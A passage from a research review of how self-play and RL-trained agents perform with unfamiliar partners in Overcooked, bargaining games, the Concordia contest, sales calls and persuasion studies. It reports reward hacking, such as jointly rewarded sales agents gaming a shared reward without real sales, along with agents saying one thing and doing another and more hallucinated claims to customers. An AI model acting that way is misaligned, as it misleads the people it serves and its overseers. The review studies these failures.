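Meta's Cicero (2022) applied the approach to the full game, in which players talk. It combined a language model with strategic reasoning that used the same kind of penalty, and Li and colleagues report that it competed successfully against people. The penalty matters more with conversation, which gives agents more ways to develop private conventions. But the method needs records of how the other players behave, and it fits the agent to the people in those records.

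### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

Strangers can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. In Overcooked, a research game based on a video game, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) expected self-play to prepare agents badly for games where both sides can gain, because a partner's mistakes reduce the agent's reward. In their zero-sum example, the agent makes the move that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In their shared-payoff example, the agent makes a move that could earn both players 8, but both get 1 because its partner makes a mistake.

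To test this, they recorded people playing together and trained two models to imitate them, each on different recordings. One model was available for training agents, and the other stood in for a new human partner. Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the stand-in. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the stand-in played worse than they did. But an agent trained with the stand-in scored far more with it, so poor coordination explained much of the drop. An agent trained with the first human model also did much better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did. The same pattern appeared with real people, but it was weaker.

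In one example, coordination fails when a person goes to fetch a dish, although it would be quicker for them to add the last onion and leave the dish to the agent. An agent that expects perfect play also goes for a dish, so nobody adds the onion.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied set of artificial partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves copies of each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learns to cook with all of these saved copies, which no longer learn. Agents trained separately develop different conventions, and the earlier copies give the new agent practice with less skilled partners. Removing the earlier copies cut the number of soups delivered per game from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human stand-in, and from 8.6 to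 1.0 with an untrained partner. In a study with 114 people, the fictitious co-play agents outscored agents trained by self-play and agents trained with a human model.

They also outscored agents from a population that had trained together. When a population trains together on a game with shared rewards, it tends to lose its variety, because each agent gains by fitting in with how the others play. In a competitive game, an agent can instead gain by finding a strategy that the others can't handle.

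The partners in fictitious co-play all learned to maximize the same reward, so they don't represent people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a person who prefers to make tomato soup. The agent adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worthless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trains its agent with partners designed to follow different conventions. In a test with 25 people on one kitchen layout, this agent was the only one of four to score above 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner.

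### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained each agent only with a copy of itself and varied the environment. They first tried this in a small grid game in which two agents score when they stand on different green squares. Two agents trained together on one layout might learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down. Either would then fail with a partner from another run that had learned the opposite.

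Jha and colleagues moved the squares and the starting positions in every game, so a rule such as "red goes up" stops working even between copies of the same agent. A rule that works in every layout, such as taking the square that the partner is not heading for, also works with strangers. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a new layout, compared with 0.955 for perfect responses to the partner.

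The Overcooked experiments used a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and every method was trained for 3 billion steps. In 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play and another method called E3T both scored 0. These scores are weak evidence against varying partners, because each of those agents had trained in only one kitchen and had learned movements specific to it. The results in the five standard kitchens are more informative. Agents trained in varied kitchens scored higher there with unfamiliar artificial partners than the other agents did, even though only the other agents had trained in those five kitchens.

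In two of the standard kitchens, with 40 people playing in each, the agents trained in varied kitchens scored higher with them than fictitious co-play did but lower than E3T. E3T adds randomness to the training partner's moves and learns to predict what the partner will do. People still rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them least. Getting out of a partner's way is useful in almost any kitchen, although it sometimes lowers the score. Further training in one kitchen improved scores with unfamiliar artificial partners there but lowered scores in new kitchens.

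Varying the environment can therefore help more than varying the partners, but Jha and colleagues did not test the two together.

### Deal or No Deal

Bargaining falls between rivalry and a shared reward, and researchers can adjust the game Deal or No Deal to be more like one or the other. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items and can score at most 10 points. The players exchange messages until one submits a private proposal listing the items it will take, and the other must then submit one too. If the two proposals together cover every item exactly once, both players get what they listed. Otherwise both score 0.

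Suppose there are one book, two hats and three balls, with these values:

| | Book | Each hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If player 1 takes the hats and one ball, it gets 7 points and player 2 gets 8. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied how much each player cares about the other's points. If X is a player's own points and Y is the other player's, the reward is

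R = X + λY

With λ = 0, the rewards in the example are 7 and 8, as in the original, partly competitive game. With λ = 1, the game is cooperative and both players get 15. With λ = −1, it is strictly competitive and the rewards are −1 and +1, so Player 1 would do better to refuse the deal and get 0.

Liao and colleagues trained a separate version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, for each objective. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself, and they fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average. They repeated this for up to ten rounds and had paid online workers play against the models. The table shows results before and after training:

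| Objective | Score in self-play | Score with people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Mixed | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Strictly competitive | always averages 0 | not reported | about 5% after training |

The 11.6 is a peak from before the tenth round, after which the score declined.

Training under the cooperative and mixed objectives helped the model play with people, mostly by improving its ability to finish a game. The untrained model reached a deal with itself in only 6.8% of games. It often failed because it invented items or contradicted what it had just agreed to. In the mixed version, scores with people rose over the rounds of training, with a correlation of 0.29. The correlation was −0.04 among games that ended in a deal, so the improvement came from reaching more deals rather than better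 ones. When Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 300 dialogues between people before self-play, it scored 4.8 with people, and self-play raised this to only 5.7.

The strictly competitive model failed to reach a deal in about 95% of its preliminary games with people. Liao and colleagues found that it had learned to list the items the other player should get, instead of its own. In self-play, both copies did this, so their proposals still added up to the full set of items. Suppose the players in the example agree that player 1 will take the hats and one ball. A model playing as player 1 would list the book and two balls. A person playing as player 2 would list the same items, and both would get 0. Because refusing is safe in this version, the model could be mistaken for a tough negotiator.

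Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to how few games earned a positive reward under this objective, which meant that an odd strategy that happened to succeed could dominate the training examples. The failure may therefore have more to do with this training method than with competitive objectives in general.

### The Concordia contest

Deal or No Deal has fixed rules and a single partner. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia contest, which put agents into unfamiliar social situations with strangers. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote the code that determined what to ask the model and what to remember.

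The agents acted by writing text, and a game master program decided what happened as a result. There were five kinds of scene:

- merchants haggle over fruit
- friends choose a pub, each with a different favorite
- workers decide whether to strike for higher pay
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma

Teams developed their agents on public scenes, and the organizers tested the agents on 14 held-out scenes with different settings and background characters. In some scenes the entrant joined a majority of background agents, while in others copies of the entrant were the majority. Two teams wrote code to detect copies of their own agent, which might have made cooperation easier when those copies were the majority, but the teams finished 20th and 23rd out of 26.

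On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest possible score in a scene, agents averaged 0.426. Only five did significantly better than the organizers' simple baseline, called the rational agent. In a final round, the five highest-ranked entrants and the baseline played with each other:

| Agent | Elo in the first phase | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
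| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

Megamind, which chose among several personalities to counter the agents around it, ranked first in the first phase, among the organizers' background agents, but last among the finalists. Cgcal, which looked for common ground while keeping track of its own expected profit, won the final. The first-phase ranking was close, since a lead of 24 points corresponds to an expected win rate of only 53%, so some change in the order was likely. Smith and colleagues also ranked the finalists by three voting methods, which all placed Cgcal first but Megamind fourth. Doing best in the first phase was still a poor guide to doing well among the finalists.

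Agents had the most trouble in scenes that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade, while the lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behavior. Agents also lost track of their goals, made selfish choices, or said one thing and did another. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the language model, Gemma 2, which is far weaker than current models, so the average score of 0.426 is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

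Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenes than on the held-out ones. The agents all used the same unmodified language model, so the model's training cannot explain the gap. The teams had repeatedly adjusted their code and prompts to do well on the public scenes, and an agent can overfit this way even if nobody trains its network.

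## Testing trained negotiators on new counterparties

RL changes a language model's weights, so thousands of training conversations with one counterparty could affect its behavior more than the Concordia teams' changes to code and prompts. In 2026, several research groups trained negotiators and then tested them on new counterparties.

### How price and deal rate combine

Most of these experiments reward the agent with its share of the surplus, or 0 if there is no deal. Over many negotiations, its average score is its deal rate multiplied by its average share per deal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a headset and the seller would take $60. A buyer that pays $70 gets three quarters of the $40 surplus, but if it closes only six deals in ten, it averages 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. A buyer that always closes at $80 averages 0.50, so it scores higher despite paying more.

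An unfamiliar seller can lower the deal rate by walking away from a low opening offer, and lower the buyer's share by conceding less. Many papers emphasize only one of these measures, which can make an agent's skill seem to transfer better or worse than it does.

### A buyer that kept about half of its score

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer on 802 products and tested it on 128 others, with four conversations per product. They then replaced the familiar Qwen3-30B seller with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, and ran the same tests with buyers that had no training in haggling:

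| Buyer | Score with the Qwen3-30B seller | Score with the GPT-5.4 seller | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.41 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.18 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.35 | 0.15 | 59% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.11 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | −0.27 | n/a |

The trained buyer's skill transferred to GPT-5.4, although its score fell from 0.77 against Qwen3-30B to 0.41. It still scored more than twice as high as any other buyer against GPT-5.4. Buyers that had never trained against Qwen3-30B lost an even larger proportion of their scores, so GPT-5.4 seems to be a harder seller for buyers in general. The trained buyer's fall therefore doesn't show that it had mostly learned Qwen3-30B's habits.

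The result is less favorable when measured in points, because the trained buyer's lead over GPT-5.4 as a buyer shrank from 0.36 to 0.23. Some of what it learned may therefore work only against Qwen3-30B. Liu and colleagues did not train a buyer against GPT-5.4, which would have shown how much more there was to gain.

The trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92% with the old seller to 75% with the new one. Dividing its scores by these rates gives a share per deal of about 0.83 with the old seller and 0.54 with the new one. In the headset example, it would pay $67 to the old seller and $78 to the new one. GPT-5.4, buying from a copy of itself, closed 91% of deals but would pay about $92. If the trained buyer had closed fewer deals at the same prices, its score would have fallen to about 0.62, so higher prices account for more of the drop than lost deals do.

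The trained buyer scored lowest, 0.12, against the original Qwen3-30B seller when that seller was instructed to refuse nearly every offer. It scored 0.70 when the seller begged for a higher price and 0.50 when the seller insulted it. As a buyer, GPT-5.4 scored about 0 against the stubborn seller, 0.38 against the begging one and 0.13 against the insulting one. Changing the original seller's instructions could therefore hurt the trained buyer more than replacing the seller with another company's model. Testing against many models, all with neutral instructions, would not reveal this.

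### A steady score and a shrinking lead

The same group's follow-up, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows the opposite pattern: the trained agent's score hardly changed, but its advantage shrank. The group trained a seller to bargain with three buyers in separate conversations. The seller could send only seven messages in total, so it had to find out which buyer had the largest budget without using too many messages on the others. All three buyers ran on a saved version of the trained buyer from the earlier study.

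The trained seller scored 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1, the best of the other sellers. The researchers then changed the market to have five buyers, nine messages and a different distribution of budgets, and let the buyers choose their own opening offers. The trained seller's score fell 7% to 0.54, while GPT-5.1's rose to 0.40.

The new market was easier because opening offers revealed more about buyers' budgets. The richest buyer made the highest opening offer 64% of the time, so a seller could do fairly well by following the first high bid. In the original market, the trained seller made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1. In the new market, the trained seller's share fell to 71%, while GPT-5.1 without reasoning reached 69%, although it contacted an average of only 1.1 buyers. The trained seller lost most of its advantage in finding the richest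 buyer, but it was still much better at getting a high price. It captured 77% of the surplus on completed deals, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1 with reasoning.

The new buyers were three snapshots from a single training run, and one of them was the buyer the seller had trained with, although the study describes them as diverse. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a new market than about new counterparties.

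### Imitation that transferred and RL that undid it

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two small Qwen3 models to bargain. They first had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargain with itself, and trained the small models to imitate a selection of these conversations. They then trained the small models using RL, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the only counterparty. After each stage, they tested the models with GPT-4.1 and with o3-mini, another OpenAI model, which they had not used in training.

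The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, captured these shares of the surplus as a buyer, counting only completed deals:

| Stage | Share with GPT-4.1 | Share with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 11% |
| After imitation | 41% | 36% |
| After imitation and RL | 20% | 12% |

The gains from imitation carried over to two new counterparties, o3-mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was also unfamiliar after the first stage because DeepSeek-R1 had played both sides of the training conversations. The buyer also closed more deals with o3-mini, 70% instead of 57%, so its average score with that seller rose from 0.06 to 0.25. On the cheapest fifth of products, its share with o3-mini rose from 2% to 32%. Bergemann and colleagues infer that the buyer had learned to scale its offers to an item's value, since memorized prices would not have helped with new products.

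Imitation worked less well for the larger, 14-billion-parameter model when it was selling. The model learned to hold out for a good price, which raised its share per deal but lowered its deal rate from 97% to 49% with GPT-4.1 and from 95% to 41% with o3-mini. The sellers' shares after imitation ranged from 51% to 68%, depending on the price of the item. Even at 68%, this seller would have averaged 0.49 × 0.68 = 0.33 with GPT-4.1, less than the 0.38 it averaged before training.

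RL then brought most deal rates back up and the shares back down. Overfitting to GPT-4.1 cannot explain the lower shares, because they fell with GPT-4.1 as well. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was

R = ½ × F + ½ × E + ½ × C + S

F is the fraction of the agent's messages that contain a readable command, and E is the fraction of those commands that run without an error. C measures consistency, so an agent loses points for accepting a worse deal than one it has already rejected. S is the surplus share, which is 0 if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a price beyond its own limit. An agent that walks away from a terrible offer therefore earns no more than one that accepts it, while closing an ordinary deal usually earns something.

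This explanation fits the larger model as a seller. Holding out against S earned it at most 0.33. After RL, it closed 99% of deals at a 40% share, which earned it 0.40. RL increased its reward by training it to accept lower prices and close more deals.

The explanation works less well for the smaller model as a buyer. After imitation, it earned about 0.70 × 0.41 = 0.28 from S with GPT-4.1. After RL, its share was 20%, so it could have earned at most 0.20 even if it had closed every deal. RL had made it worse at this part of its objective. The other three terms, together worth up to 1.5 points, may be responsible, since an agent that accepts quickly has fewer chances to issue a broken command or contradict itself. The training run may also have simply gone badly, as the study was a small pilot.

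Liu and colleagues' buyer also earned 0 when it made no deal, and RL made it bargain much harder, so a reward of 0 for no deal is not enough to make an agent give in. However, their buyer earned no points for correct formatting and lost a full point for offering more than its budget.

The harm from the missing penalty was clearer in negotiations where the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal. As the seller, with o3-mini as the buyer, the smaller model made a deal in 4% of these cases before training and 0.25% after imitation. After RL, it made a deal in 6.5% of cases with o3-mini and 4% with GPT-4.1. The difference between the two buyers is only ten negotiations out of 400, but selling at a loss would be a costly mistake in a new market.

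### Training both sides at once

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the formula for the gap between training and deployment reward, argue that the underlying problem is a fixed counterparty. Their alternative, isolated bilateral RL (IB-RL), trains a separate model for each side of the conversation. Each model has its own reward and learns only from the text it wrote. In 70% of training conversations, both sides use their latest versions. In the rest, one side meets an older version of the other, which helps keep training stable.

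They tested IB-RL on Deal or No Deal, the game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. All the agents below started from a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement, followed by the average score, where 1 means getting every item in every game:

| Training method | With its training partner | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With GLM-5.2 | With a copy of itself |
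|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen partner | 90%, 0.68 | 60%, 0.19 | 79%, 0.29 | 56%, 0.34 |
| Fixed DeepSeek partner | 86%, 0.53 | 86%, 0.53 | 88%, 0.52 | 46%, 0.30 |
| IB-RL, first agent | 97%, 0.55 | 98%, 0.57 | 95%, 0.56 | 72%, 0.50 |
| IB-RL, second agent | 97%, 0.79 | 93%, 0.57 | 93%, 0.63 | 71%, 0.49 |

The agent with the fixed Qwen partner is a clear example of what Wang and colleagues describe. Its average score fell by more than half when it was paired with GLM-5.2 and by nearly three quarters with DeepSeek.

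By contrast, the agent trained with a fixed DeepSeek partner did as well with GLM-5.2, which it had never met, as with DeepSeek. Its results collapsed only when it met a copy of itself. The GLM-5.2 result suggests that its skill was not specific to DeepSeek, although Wang and colleagues count the collapse as evidence that it was. Two copies of a tough negotiator may both refuse to give way, even if each does well with other counterparties. DeepSeek, which nobody had trained to exploit a particular partner in this game, reached agreement in only 75% of games with itself. The collapse would still be a practical problem if many companies used the same agent.

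Training against a strong partner does not always solve the problem, though. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, the agent trained against DeepSeek reached agreement in 57% of games with DeepSeek but only 41% with GLM-5.2.

IB-RL agents also learned things that worked only on their training partners. The second agent's average score fell from 0.79 with its training partner to 0.57 with DeepSeek and 0.63 with GLM-5.2. It still did at least as well as the agents trained against fixed partners, so an agent whose score drops a lot from training to testing can still be a good choice.

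Wang and colleagues emphasize agreement rates, which make IB-RL's advantage look larger than it is. With DeepSeek, IB-RL's first agent reached agreement in 98% of games, compared with 86% for the agent that had trained against DeepSeek, but their average scores were much closer, at 0.57 and 0.53. Agreement can also fall without loss of profit. The 4-billion-parameter agent with a fixed Qwen partner reached agreement in 87% of games with that partner and 52% with DeepSeek, but its average score stayed at about 0.23 because its deals with DeepSeek were worth more to it.

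### Selling to an unfamiliar customer

The second test of IB-RL used sales calls in Chinese, in which an agent calls a potential car buyer and tries to get permission to add them on the messaging app WeChat. The models first learned from about 50,000 transcripts of real calls and then practiced with simulated customers. For the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 new customers, and each agent called every customer three times.

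Wang and colleagues report how many customers agreed in at least one, at least two or all three of these calls. Adding the three percentages and dividing by three gives the success rate of a single call:

| Customer used in RL | At least one success | Three successes | Success per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 63% | 5% | 30% |
| Fixed Qwen model | 79% | 10% | 43% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 20% | 53% |
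| Pool of three fixed models | 64% | 5% | 32% |
| Customer trained alongside (IB-RL) | 90% | 24% | 59% |

Negotiators trained with RL against one fixed customer also did better against a new one. When DeepSeek played the customer in training, the success rate per call rose from 30% to 53%, and IB-RL added another six percentage points.

One agent trained with a pool of three customers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a larger Qwen model), with one chosen at random for each customer profile. Surprisingly, it did much worse than the agent that trained with DeepSeek alone and hardly better than one with no RL. During training, it earned the most from DeepSeek, and Wang and colleagues suggest that what it learned from the other two customers interfered with its strategy for DeepSeek. It also had to divide its practice among three customers, so longer training might have helped. The varied partners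 that worked well in Overcooked included many half-trained and untrained agents, whereas this pool had no easy customers for the agent to start with. A single training run shows that adding counterparties can hurt performance, but it cannot separate these explanations.

The sales agent and the customer needed separate rewards. When they shared one, they settled on behavior that raised it without producing real sales, and the percentage of customers who agreed at least once fell from 90% to 38%.

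Wang and colleagues also tracked success with one fixed simulated customer during training. The agents that trained against a fixed customer improved and then leveled off. IB-RL's agent improved at first and then got worse, but it later did best with the new customers. A developer who chose a method by its results with the fixed customer would therefore have passed over IB-RL.

With smaller models, the extra sales may have come with more false claims. GPT-5.5 checked the agents' claims against the customer details they had received. With 4-billion-parameter models, IB-RL had a hallucination rate of 29%, compared with 10% for training against a fixed Qwen customer. With 9-billion-parameter models, IB-RL's rate was about 9%, no higher than that of the other RL agents. All the test customers were simulated, and real customers might not say yes as often. Two people who reviewed 200 of the calls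 mostly agreed with the recorded outcomes, but this only shows that the simulated customers said yes.

### When other sellers want the same customer

In all of these tests except the multi-buyer market, one buyer negotiates alone with one seller. In a freight market, a trucking company can agree on a price with a customer and still lose the job to a cheaper rival. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) simulates this kind of market with nine negotiating programs, each of which can act as a shipper, who has goods to move, or a carrier, who moves them.

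Every shipper first bargained over price with every carrier. A matching procedure then paired them up, with shippers preferring the cheapest agreed price and carriers preferring the highest. Each carrier could serve only one shipper, and a carrier without a match earned nothing. The researchers ran the market with nine programs on each side, with only seven carriers and with only seven shippers. A selection of the carriers' results shows how often each found a match and its average margin over the reference price:

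| Carrier | Equal numbers | Few carriers | Few shippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, trained in isolated talks | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| RL, trained with rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Imitation of a stronger program | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Optimization of each offer | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| Fixed rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The first RL agent had trained with one shipper at a time and earned reward for agreeing on a high price. It did very well when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, they could choose cheaper carriers, and the agent's match rate fell to 16%. It still earned a high average margin of about $255 on the few jobs it got.

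The agent had trained with five of the nine shipper programs, and the same programs took part in all three markets, so unfamiliar counterparties were probably not the main cause. The markets differed in the competition around the negotiation. A test with new shippers, one at a time, could easily have missed the problem.

The second RL agent, which trained with rivals, kept its match rate above 90% in every market. The program with fixed rules did too, without any training, so the stable match rate is weak evidence that training with rivals worked. The second RL agent also earned no more than the first when shippers were scarce, because it accepted much lower prices. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced these low prices to another mismatch. One of the agent's inputs describes how its other negotiations are going, but this input never changed during training, so the agent never learned to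 hold out for more when it had good alternatives. The researchers kept the input fixed during the tournament too, so that the agent would not receive values it had never seen.

Match rates are no better than agreement rates as a measure of success. The carrier with fixed rules found the most work when shippers were scarce, but it lost an average of $62.

### How well rankings hold up

Someone choosing a negotiating agent may care less about its exact score than about whether the agent that does best in testing will also do best in use. Among language models, rankings have so far stayed fairly stable when the opponent changes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, seven buyers faced both the Qwen3-30B and the GPT-5.4 sellers. Only two of the 21 pairs of buyers changed order, and both included Kimi K2, which did relatively worse against GPT-5.4.

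Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 came first and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro second, whether they were buying or selling. These rankings average over all five counterparties, and an agent's advantage varied a great deal between them. As a seller, o3 captured 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, but 68% from a copy of itself.

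Rankings were less stable when the market changed. In the freight tournament, the RL carrier trained in isolated talks ranked second by average margin when there were equal numbers of carriers and shippers, first when carriers were scarce, and fifth when shippers were scarce.

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tests agents in a simulation of six countries that negotiate tariffs and trade. The simulation carries out the agreements within limits such as each country's production capacity, then scores the health of each economy. The researchers' own agent, TACTIC, keeps a record of how past deals turned out. It had the best average score and did better than the other agents against three of four opponents. Against the fourth, a simple rule-based opponent, TACTIC scored 63.1 and an agent with a more basic memory scored 65.4. Each figure averages only five games, so this reversal could be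 chance.

Kong and colleagues argue that agreement rates are a poor guide to value. One agent reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1, compared with 68.8 for TACTIC. But ranking all five agents by agreement rate gives the same order as ranking them by score, with TACTIC first in both. Agreement rates were a poor guide here only to how far apart the agents' scores were.

TACTIC's score also rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 games against the same opponent, while a version that kept no memory between games reached only 65.2. Since the opponent and the countries each side controlled never changed, some of this improvement may come from knowledge of that opponent.

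### Why opening offers may transfer

If a trained buyer does well with several language models, this might be because it understands each one or because they all share a weakness. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. In its experiments, language models negotiated over several features of a deal at once. Models given information about their counterparty's preferences represented them accurately early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They often offered the other side what it wanted without asking for something valuable in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, and much less on what each side valued.

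Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to open very low. If the first offer pulls the final price towards it in negotiations with most language models, opening low would work on many of them without any understanding of the particular seller. The ring attack in Go was somewhat similar, since it exploited a mistake common to many programs. The pull of first offers would also explain why o3 did so well in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, where it opened at about three times its cost as a seller while the other models opened at about twice theirs. Nobody has yet tested this directly, for example by forcing the trained buyer to start with an ordinary offer and measuring how much of its advantage remains.

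Other tactics may depend more on which generation of model they are used against. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) found that a model could improve its payoff against GPT-4 by 20% by pretending to be desperate. In Liu and colleagues' more recent tests, a desperate seller reduced GPT-5.4's score as a buyer by only about 5%, and the trained buyer's by 9%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different games, but a tactic that works on current models may not work on later ones.

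### Bargaining with people and other companies' agents

None of the negotiators trained in these 2026 studies faced a person, but opening offers affect people too. Bergemann and colleagues cite agents from 2022, trained on records of eBay negotiations, that did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer. So an aggressive opening could plausibly also help a language model against people.

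People differ from language models in ways that could matter a lot to a trained agent. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which calculate their moves from probabilities, in the same trading game. The language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. People made strategic concessions and cared about fairness, while the Bayesian agents pursued surplus aggressively and often rejected offers. Total surplus could be similar despite these differences. An agent trained with language models may therefore learn to expect counterparties to accept most offers. A person who finds a $10 opening offer for a $70 product insulting might leave, and the agent would have had little practice at preventing this.

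The closest test of whether training helps a model bargain with people is still the Deal or No Deal experiment with GPT-3.5, in which training helped mostly by teaching the model to finish games. Field trials are more realistic but don't test this. Bergemann and colleagues mention FishBargain, a 2025 agent that its developers tested with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for used goods. It has separate components for reading prices, planning and writing messages, but its developers did not retrain the underlying model. Anthropic's office markets involved real goods and real owners, but Claude models bargained on both sides. Some companies use agents to negotiate with outside suppliers, but a good price in one of these deals doesn't show what training contributed. Measuring that would require sending trained and untrained versions of the same agent to randomly chosen suppliers,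 and counting failed talks as well as closed deals.

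## Testing whether persuasion works on new targets

Bargaining is partly persuasion, since a buyer may get a lower price by convincing the seller that the item is worth less. Models trained to negotiate have rarely faced people, but researchers have measured how persuasive language models are in thousands of conversations with people. In these studies, a persuader tries to change what a target believes or does.

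### Beliefs, agreements and choices

The most common measure is change in stated belief. The target rates its agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, has a conversation, and rates the claim again. Ratings also change for other reasons, so careful experiments include a control group that chats about something unrelated. If the average rating rises from 40 to 55 after persuasion and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect is 13 points.

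Other studies measure whether the target agrees to do something, such as accept a plan or donate money. A third group counts successes in a game, such as how often a target picks the quiz answer the persuader argued for.

A persuader that does well on one measure may do badly on another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found AI's effects on attitudes and behavior could be uncorrelated. Conversations full of information, which are good at changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

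### Many persuaders, many targets

A cross-play table for persuasion has a row for each persuader and a column for each target. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which five language models each played both roles. The target rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 during the conversation and again at the end. The persuader's score was the change in that rating, adjusted for the target's initial agreement. Some claims were matters of opinion, and others were false answers to factual questions.

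Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both beat Claude 3 Haiku by 30%. Persuaders' average scores were fairly similar for opinions and falsehoods, but how easily a target was persuaded depended heavily on the subject. GPT-4o resisted falsehoods over 50% better than Llama-3.3-70B, yet in long arguments about opinions it was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that models differ far more in how easily they are persuaded than in how well they persuade.

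The target therefore affects a persuader's score a lot but seems to affect its rank less. However, these ranks come from averages over all the targets, and averages, like Elo ratings, can hide the fact that a persuader does well with most targets but badly with one.

A model can be good at persuading others and still be easy to persuade. Llama-3.3-70B was among the most persuasive models, but it was also the easiest to persuade when the persuader could send only one message. OpenAI's o4-mini was good at both persuading and resisting persuasion. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) argues that explicit reasoning improves both abilities, which would fit the result for o4-mini, a reasoning model. *AREG* (2026) points out that if the two abilities are only weakly linked, a model trained to influence others could still be easy to manipulate.

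Some of the differences between targets may be measurement error. Llama-3.3-70B ended one conversation by reporting complete support for the false claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach. Its stated reason was that the claim could be a useful teaching tool if presented as a joke and followed by the facts. When Bozdag and colleagues asked for its view of false claims in multiple-choice form, its answer matched its reported stance only 69% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. Llama may therefore be less gullible than its scores suggest.

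### Why simulated people can mislead

A language model playing a person may be too easy to persuade because training made it agreeable, or too hard because training gave it a fixed answer on the topic. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both problems.

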